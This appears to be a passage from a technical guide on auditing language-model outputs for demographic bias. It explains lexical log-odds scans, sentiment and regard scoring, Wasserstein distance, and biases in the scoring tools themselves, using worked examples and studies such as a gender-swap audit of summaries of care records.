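A scan needs only the text of the answers, so an auditor could run one on a company's logs without prompting the model. But if the logged prompts about men and women differ in other ways, the answers may differ because of that. It is safer to write each prompt in one version per group, as in a swap audit, and then scan the answers.

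### Counting words

The simplest lexical scan counts words from a list drawn up in advance, such as words for stereotypically male and female traits. Islam (2026), in *Who Gets Which Message?*, used such lists on short messages about energy and climate that GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large wrote for men, women and four age groups. Suppose "driven" accounts for 25 of 500 adjectives in the messages for men and 10 of 600 in those for women. Islam adds 1 to each count, so that none is zero, and divides one group's odds by the other's. The result is (26/476) / (11/591), or 2.93. (The paper gives 2.47, which appears to be a slip.)

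Messages for men and young people tended to be more assertive, while those for women and older people had more warmth, care and tradition. The differences grew when the prompt also gave a theme and a region. The prompts told the models to tailor each message to its audience, so some difference was to be expected. The results are better evidence of which stereotypes the models use when asked to tailor a message than of how they treat people who haven't asked for tailoring.

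A word list can reveal only differences that its author thought of. Comparing every word in the answers avoids this limit, but requires a good way to rank the words. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin’ Words*, tried several rankings on speeches about abortion by Democrats and Republicans in the US Senate. Ranking words by the difference in their share of each party's speech put "to" and "the" near the top. Ranking them by odds ratio favoured rare words. For example, the odds of a Republican using "April" were 7.4 times those of a Democrat, compared with 5.4 times for forms of "baby".

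Neither ranking accounts for how much a count varies by chance. A common remedy is to drop stop words, but these include "her", which matters in a debate about abortion.

Monroe and colleagues instead divide the logarithm of the odds ratio by its standard error. If a word occurs *y<sub>A</sub>* times in *n<sub>A</sub>* words about group *A*, and *y<sub>B</sub>* times in *n<sub>B</sub>* words about group *B*, then

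$$\delta = \log\frac{y_A}{n_A-y_A} - \log\frac{y_B}{n_B-y_B}, \qquad SE \approx \sqrt{\frac{1}{y_A}+\frac{1}{y_B}}, \qquad z = \frac{\delta}{SE}$$

Suppose "emotional" occurs 30 times in 10,000 words about women and 10 times in 10,000 words about men. The log-odds ratio is log(30/9,970) − log(10/9,990), or 1.10. The standard error is √(1/30 + 1/10), or 0.37, so *z* is about 3.0. If the model used the word equally often for both groups, chance would produce a *z* this far from zero about 0.3% of the time.

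Two more invented words show what the division achieves:

| | Per 10,000 words about women | Per 10,000 words about men | Difference | Odds ratio | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 600 | 550 | 50 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| "emotional" | 30 | 10 | 20 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| "harpist" | 6 | 1 | 5 | 6.0 | 1.7 |

"The" has the largest difference and "harpist" the largest odds ratio, but only "emotional" passes the usual threshold of 1.96.

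Some common words still ranked too high in the Senate speeches, so Monroe and colleagues added imaginary occurrences to both parties' counts, in proportion to how common each word was in Senate speech generally. Suppose an auditor adds 5,000 imaginary words to each group, including 10 occurrences of "emotional". The counts become 40 and 20 in 15,000 words, the log-odds ratio falls to 0.69 and *z* falls to 2.5. This lowers the scores of words that are common everywhere more than those of words typical of the topic. In the Senate speeches, it removed "the", "not" and "of" from the 20 most Republican words and brought in "infant" and "brutal".

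A *z* of 3.0 is weaker evidence if the auditor has tested every word. With 5,000 different words, a Bonferroni correction raises the threshold to about 4.4, so "emotional" would fall below it.

The standard error also assumes that occurrences are independent, but a model that has written "emotional" once may repeat it in the same answer. If the occurrences came in threes, the standard error would be about 0.63 and *z* only 1.7. The auditor can avoid this problem by counting the answers that contain the word instead of counting every occurrence.

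*Marked Personas* (2023) uses this kind of scan to find stereotypes without a predefined list of them. It has a model describe imagined people from different groups, then finds the words that distinguish a group from one usually treated as the default. Descriptions by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 contained more stereotypes than descriptions written by people from the same prompts. *Gender and Race Bias in Consumer Product Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026) applies the method to shopping advice. The word "rice" had a log-odds ratio of 3.77 in recommendations for Asian women, so its odds were about 43 times those in the comparison group.

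### Scoring the tone

The oldest sentiment tools look words up in a lexicon that gives each a positive or negative score, then combine the scores. If "kind" counts +2 and "alone" counts −1, "a kind man who lived alone" gets +1. VADER, a popular tool of this type, adds rules for things like negation. Other tools are classifiers trained on texts that people have labelled. SiEBERT, for example, was trained on 15 collections of reviews and social media posts to label a text as positive or negative.

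Both types measure the tone of the text as a whole, which may differ from how it portrays the person it describes. *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposed measuring regard, which is how favourably a text leads readers to see a group. A sentence about a pimp whose friend was happy has positive sentiment but negative regard, and the reverse is true of a sentence about someone known for kindness who died alone.

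Sheng and colleagues had people rate 360 sentences written by language models for both sentiment and regard, after replacing the group names with "XYZ" so the group couldn't affect the ratings. When the prompt asked what someone was known for or how others saw them, the two ratings correlated at 0.95. For prompts about jobs, the correlation was 0.70, because a neutral sentence can mention a job that people look down on. VADER's sentiment scores correlated with the ratings of regard at 0.69 and 0.54 for the two kinds of prompt, respectively.

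They then trained BERT to predict regard, using 212 sentences. It was right on a little under 80% of the 30 test sentences, but because the test set was so small, the 95% confidence interval extends about 15 percentage points either way. In text by GPT-2, the classifier found more negative regard for Black than for White people and for gay than for straight people. It also found more negative regard for men than for women in response to prompts about reputation, while the reverse was true for prompts about jobs.

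An auditor could compare the groups' average scores, but averages can hide differences here as they do with attribution. Suppose every answer about one group scores 0.5, while half the answers about another score 0.1 and half score 0.9. Both averages are 0.5. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, compare the whole distributions with the Wasserstein distance:

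$$W_1 = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\,\Big|P(S_A > \tau) - P(S_B > \tau)\Big|$$

*S<sub>A</sub>* and *S<sub>B</sub>* are the sentiment scores of answers about the two groups, from 0 to 1, and τ is a cut-off drawn uniformly from the same range. For each cut-off, the auditor finds the share of each group's answers that score above it and takes the difference between the two shares. The distance is the average of these differences, which is 0.4 in the example above.

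Huang and colleagues had GPT-2 continue "My friend is a baker, and we..." 1,000 times, and did the same with "an accountant". The bakers' continuations were more positive, with a distance of 0.13 between the two sentiment distributions. Occupations aren't demographic groups, but they used the same method for countries and for male and female names.

The distance is never negative, so chance makes it larger than zero even when the groups don't differ. If both groups' scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, samples of 1,000 answers per group would differ by about 0.014 on average, and samples of 20 by about 0.10. The result for bakers and accountants is therefore much too large to be noise, but the same distance from 20 answers each could be due to chance. The auditor still needs the averages to see which group the model describes more warmly.

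### Summaries of care records

Scans of summaries are useful because the auditor knows what information the model had. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) used social workers' notes on 617 older people in London. Llama 3 rewrote each note with the person's gender changed, and Rickman kept only pairs that matched in sentence count and length. Llama 3, Google's Gemma and two older models, BART and T5, then summarised both versions at six maximum lengths, producing 29,616 summaries.

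Llama 3's summaries showed no significant gender differences in sentiment, themes or individual words. Gemma's showed many:

| Occurrences in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Words about physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Words about mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |

"Text" is on the list because Gemma often began a woman's summary with a phrase such as "The text describes", but began a man's by referring to him directly. In one pair of summaries, the man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman had "subsequent health complications". Rickman searched the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which a model had invented a diagnosis, so the differences came mainly from models leaving out details about women.

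Gemma's summaries of women were slightly more positive, by 0.007 on the regard classifier and 0.042 on SiEBERT, both on scales from 0 to 1. Councils allocate care by need, so a more positive summary could get a woman less help. An auditor needs the word counts to see this risk, because the sentiment scores alone might suggest that the model favoured women. The study didn't test whether social workers would make different decisions after reading the two versions.

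The tests for health themes treat every word as independent evidence, but each model summarised each version six times, so the p-values may be too small. Rickman was stricter with individual words, which had to pass both a test on total counts, corrected for multiple comparisons, and a regression comparing the male and female versions of the same record.

### Associations in thousands of stories

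A lexical scan counts "anxious" and "worried" as different words, so it would miss a pattern that a model words differently each time. Pan, Raj and Zhu (2026), in *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations*, scan for concepts instead. They had three small open models write short stories about two characters of different genders, races or religions in 87 locations, such as a school. Each model wrote 29,580 stories per prompt setting (8,700 for gender and 10,440 each for race and religion).

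Another language model, Qwen3-32B, listed each character's main traits and split compound ones into single concepts. Software then merged concepts with similar meanings. Pan and colleagues kept a concept for a group if it passed a significance test and had a positive distinctiveness score:

$$S(Y,A) = \frac{n_A(Y) - \min_B n_B(Y)}{N_A}$$

Here *n<sub>A</sub>*(*Y*) is the number of characters from group *A* with concept *Y*, *N<sub>A</sub>* is the total number of characters from group *A*, and the minimum is over the other groups. Finally, Qwen3-32B removed concepts that belong to a group by definition, such as "female" for women.

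With the basic prompt, Llama 3.2 3B produced 277 associations for women and 167 for men. In healthcare settings, women more often "experienced anxiety" and men more often supported a friend. Other associations were less familiar as stereotypes, such as the one linking Black characters with entrepreneurship. In a manual check of 50 stories, 93% of the extracted concepts were correct, and the extraction missed about 1% of the concepts present.

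The selection rule is more doubtful. The score compares a group with the lowest of the others, so with four groups a concept can count as distinctive for three of them. If a concept occurs for 50, 40, 30 and 20 of the 100 characters in each group, the scores are 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0. "Nostalgic", for example, is among the strongest associations for both White and Asian characters in the same type of location. This overlap probably helps explain why the totals for races and religions, at 590 to 832 per group, are much higher than those for genders. The rule also does not correct for the number of concepts tested, so some of these associations are likely due to chance.

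Most of the basic stories were about people cooperating or supporting each other, which can hide negative associations, so Pan and colleagues also asked for stories about conflict and disappointment. The number of associations for women rose from 277 to 524, and "struggles to communicate" became more common for Asian characters. An auditor who scans only pleasant answers could miss a stereotype that appears when a user asks for a story where something goes wrong.

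### Sentiment tools with biases of their own

A sentiment tool may score otherwise identical sentences differently depending on whom they mention. In *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) used sentence pairs such as "My daughter feels devastated" and "My son feels devastated" to test 219 competition entries. Most showed a significant bias. Of the 46 systems that rated anger, 21 gave consistently higher scores to sentences about women and 13 to sentences about men.

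The average differences for anger were about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is between the gaps of 0.007 and 0.042 that Rickman measured in Gemma's summaries, so a tool's own bias could create or hide a gap of that size.

Later tools have not solved the problem. In *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026) used 1.7 million social media posts that users had tagged with their own mood. Lexicons, trained classifiers and language models all made more errors on posts by men. If a tool detects sadness in 70% of sad posts by women and 60% of those by men, women will appear 17% sadder even when both groups are equally sad. Smirnov and colleagues calculated that errors alone could create a gap of more than 10% in 48% of the combinations of tool and mood they tested.

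People made the same mistake in a smaller dataset, misjudging the emotion in 27.8% of texts by men and 23.6% of texts by women. A tool can therefore agree closely with human labels and still be biased. But these results concern the writer's gender, while most scans compare one model's texts about different groups. The results matter most when an auditor has a model write as a man or a woman.

Rickman dealt with the problem by testing three tools on the original and gender-swapped care notes before using them. One gave significantly different scores to the two versions, so Rickman dropped it. This check takes little effort, and every sentiment scan should include it. An auditor could also replace the group words in the answers with a neutral placeholder before scoring, as Sheng and colleagues did for their human raters.

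Another approach is to combine tools. *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs* (2025) uses the majority vote of three classifiers, which matched human judgement on 83.5% of 200 sentences. Voting reduces errors specific to one tool but not errors the tools share, and Smirnov and colleagues found that very different tools were biased in the same direction.

### Polite stereotypes and missing facts

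Even a perfect sentiment tool would miss some harmful text. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) gives patronising praise as an example, along with stories that dehumanise a group in superficially positive terms. A reference letter that calls a woman delightful might get the same high score as one that calls a man brilliant.

This may be one reason scans of newer models find so little. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports few notable differences in sentiment between groups. In one of the larger differences, Llama 3.1 70B's texts about Asian people had a median score of 0.13 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with at least 0.17 for other ethnic groups. Results for the same group also varied by model. Among age groups, baby boomers got the most positive texts from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the least positive from Command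 R+.

Auditors should run a lexical scan even if the sentiment scores match, because it can distinguish "delightful" from "brilliant". Other measures can capture qualities that have little to do with tone. Islam scores how forceful a message is by counting active verbs, confident words such as "must", hedges such as "might", and commands. *AccessEval* (2025), which looks for bias against disabled people, uses VADER and regard but also has a language model judge whether each answer is accurate and complete, which a warm tone does not guarantee.

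Positive language can be inaccurate. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) found that language models summarising people's life stories made events sound more positive than they had been for the person. Comparing each summary with its source would reveal this. An accurate account of a group's history may have to be negative, so *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) subtracts the negative regard of a Wikipedia reference text from that of the model's answer.

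Scans also have trouble detecting missing facts and viewpoints. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) defines omissive bias as a model's failure to include a relevant perspective or group. Comparing groups can reveal what a model leaves out more often for one of them, as in Gemma's summaries of women, but not what it leaves out for everyone. If a model never mentioned a religious view in its answers to ethical questions, the omission wouldn't make word counts differ between users.

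To detect such gaps, the auditor needs to know what a good answer would contain. For summaries, the auditor can consult the source text. *LLMs Do Not See Age* (2025) checks whether summaries of medical studies keep, drop or invent information about patients' ages. For open questions, someone has to list what belongs in the answer, so they must again know beforehand what to look for.

### Results that change with the settings

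Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, showed how easily a scan's result can change. They divided the average score of texts about women by the average for texts about men, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. For the same kind of GPT-2 text, VADER gave a ratio of 1.03, with the higher average for women, and a trained classifier gave 0.94, with the higher average for men. Both ratios are close to 1, so the disagreement could be due to chance.

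Other disagreements were larger. For one set of GPT-3 texts, one tool gave a toxicity ratio of 1.83 and another gave 0.85. With GPT-2, the toxicity ratio between women and men also rose with text length, from 1.07 at 10 tokens to 1.43 at 50. Changing the temperature could reverse which gender got the more toxic text.

Using a ratio adds to the instability. For texts about Sikhism and Hinduism, the ratio of average toxicities was about 18 at 10 tokens and 3.8 at 40. Averages as low as 0.018 and 0.001 would produce a ratio of 18. Reporting both averages would show when a large ratio comes from such small values.

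GPT-2 and GPT-3 produced much less consistent text than current models do, so the effects of length and temperature may be smaller now. The choice of tool still matters, because the scores from SiEBERT and the regard classifier had a correlation of only 0.09 in Rickman's data. As the summaries got longer, the regard scores rose and SiEBERT's fell.

Akyürek and colleagues recommend reporting results for several prompt sets, settings and tools in one table, with human ratings of a sample. If an auditor wants to know how a particular product treats its users, the table should list that product's settings first. Other settings show whether the result changes easily, but they don't describe what users receive.

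### Comparing and combining the methods

| | Attribution (LIME, SHAP) | Counterfactual swaps | Scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it examines | Words of the prompt | Effect of a chosen change to the prompt | Words and tone of the answers |
| Access needed | Ability to send prompts, and preferably token probabilities | Ability to send prompts | Answers only, which may already exist |
| Model calls | For a 20-word prompt, 20 with occlusion and 200 to 5,000 with LIME | Two per prompt, over hundreds or thousands of prompts | One per answer, often thousands of answers, or none if the answers exist |
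| What it can discover unprompted | Influential prompt words that nobody suspected | Nothing beyond the chosen change | Unexpected differences in wording or content between chosen groups |
| What it misses | Signals spread over many words, and effects outside the output measure | Proxies and words that nobody thought to swap | The cause of a difference, and facts missing for every group |

The call counts for attribution and swaps are based on one answer per prompt. A full audit can take many requests; Vohra and Ravikiran's took 40,726.

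The three methods can complement one another. Scanning finds a difference in the answers, attribution identifies words in the prompt that may cause it, and swapping those words tests whether they do.

Suppose an auditor scans a model's summaries of ordinary care records and finds "complex medical history" more often in the summaries for men. These records aren't matched pairs, so the men may have had more illnesses. To use attribution, the auditor needs an output measure, such as the probability that the model writes "complex" just before "medical history". Attribution then estimates how much each part of the record raises that probability. For a difference in tone, the auditor could use the sentiment or regard score instead.

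A care record may say "he" dozens of times, so the auditor should hide all the gendered words together and give them one score. Scoring the rest of the record by sentence limits the number of prompts. A record with 20 sentences then has 21 units, counting the gendered words as one. At ten masked prompts per unit, that is 210 prompts per record, or 10,500 for 50 records.

Suppose the gendered words and a sentence about repeated falls get the highest scores. To avoid testing the idea on the data that suggested it, the auditor then makes two separate swaps in new records. One changes only the person's gender, and the other replaces the repeated falls with a single minor fall. If changing men to women removes "complex" much more often than it adds it, the model is treating men and women with otherwise identical records differently. If only the second swap has an effect, the model is responding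 to a difference in health, and whether men in these records really fell more often is a separate question about the records. If neither swap has an effect, attribution scored the wrong words highest, and the difference in the scan remains unexplained.
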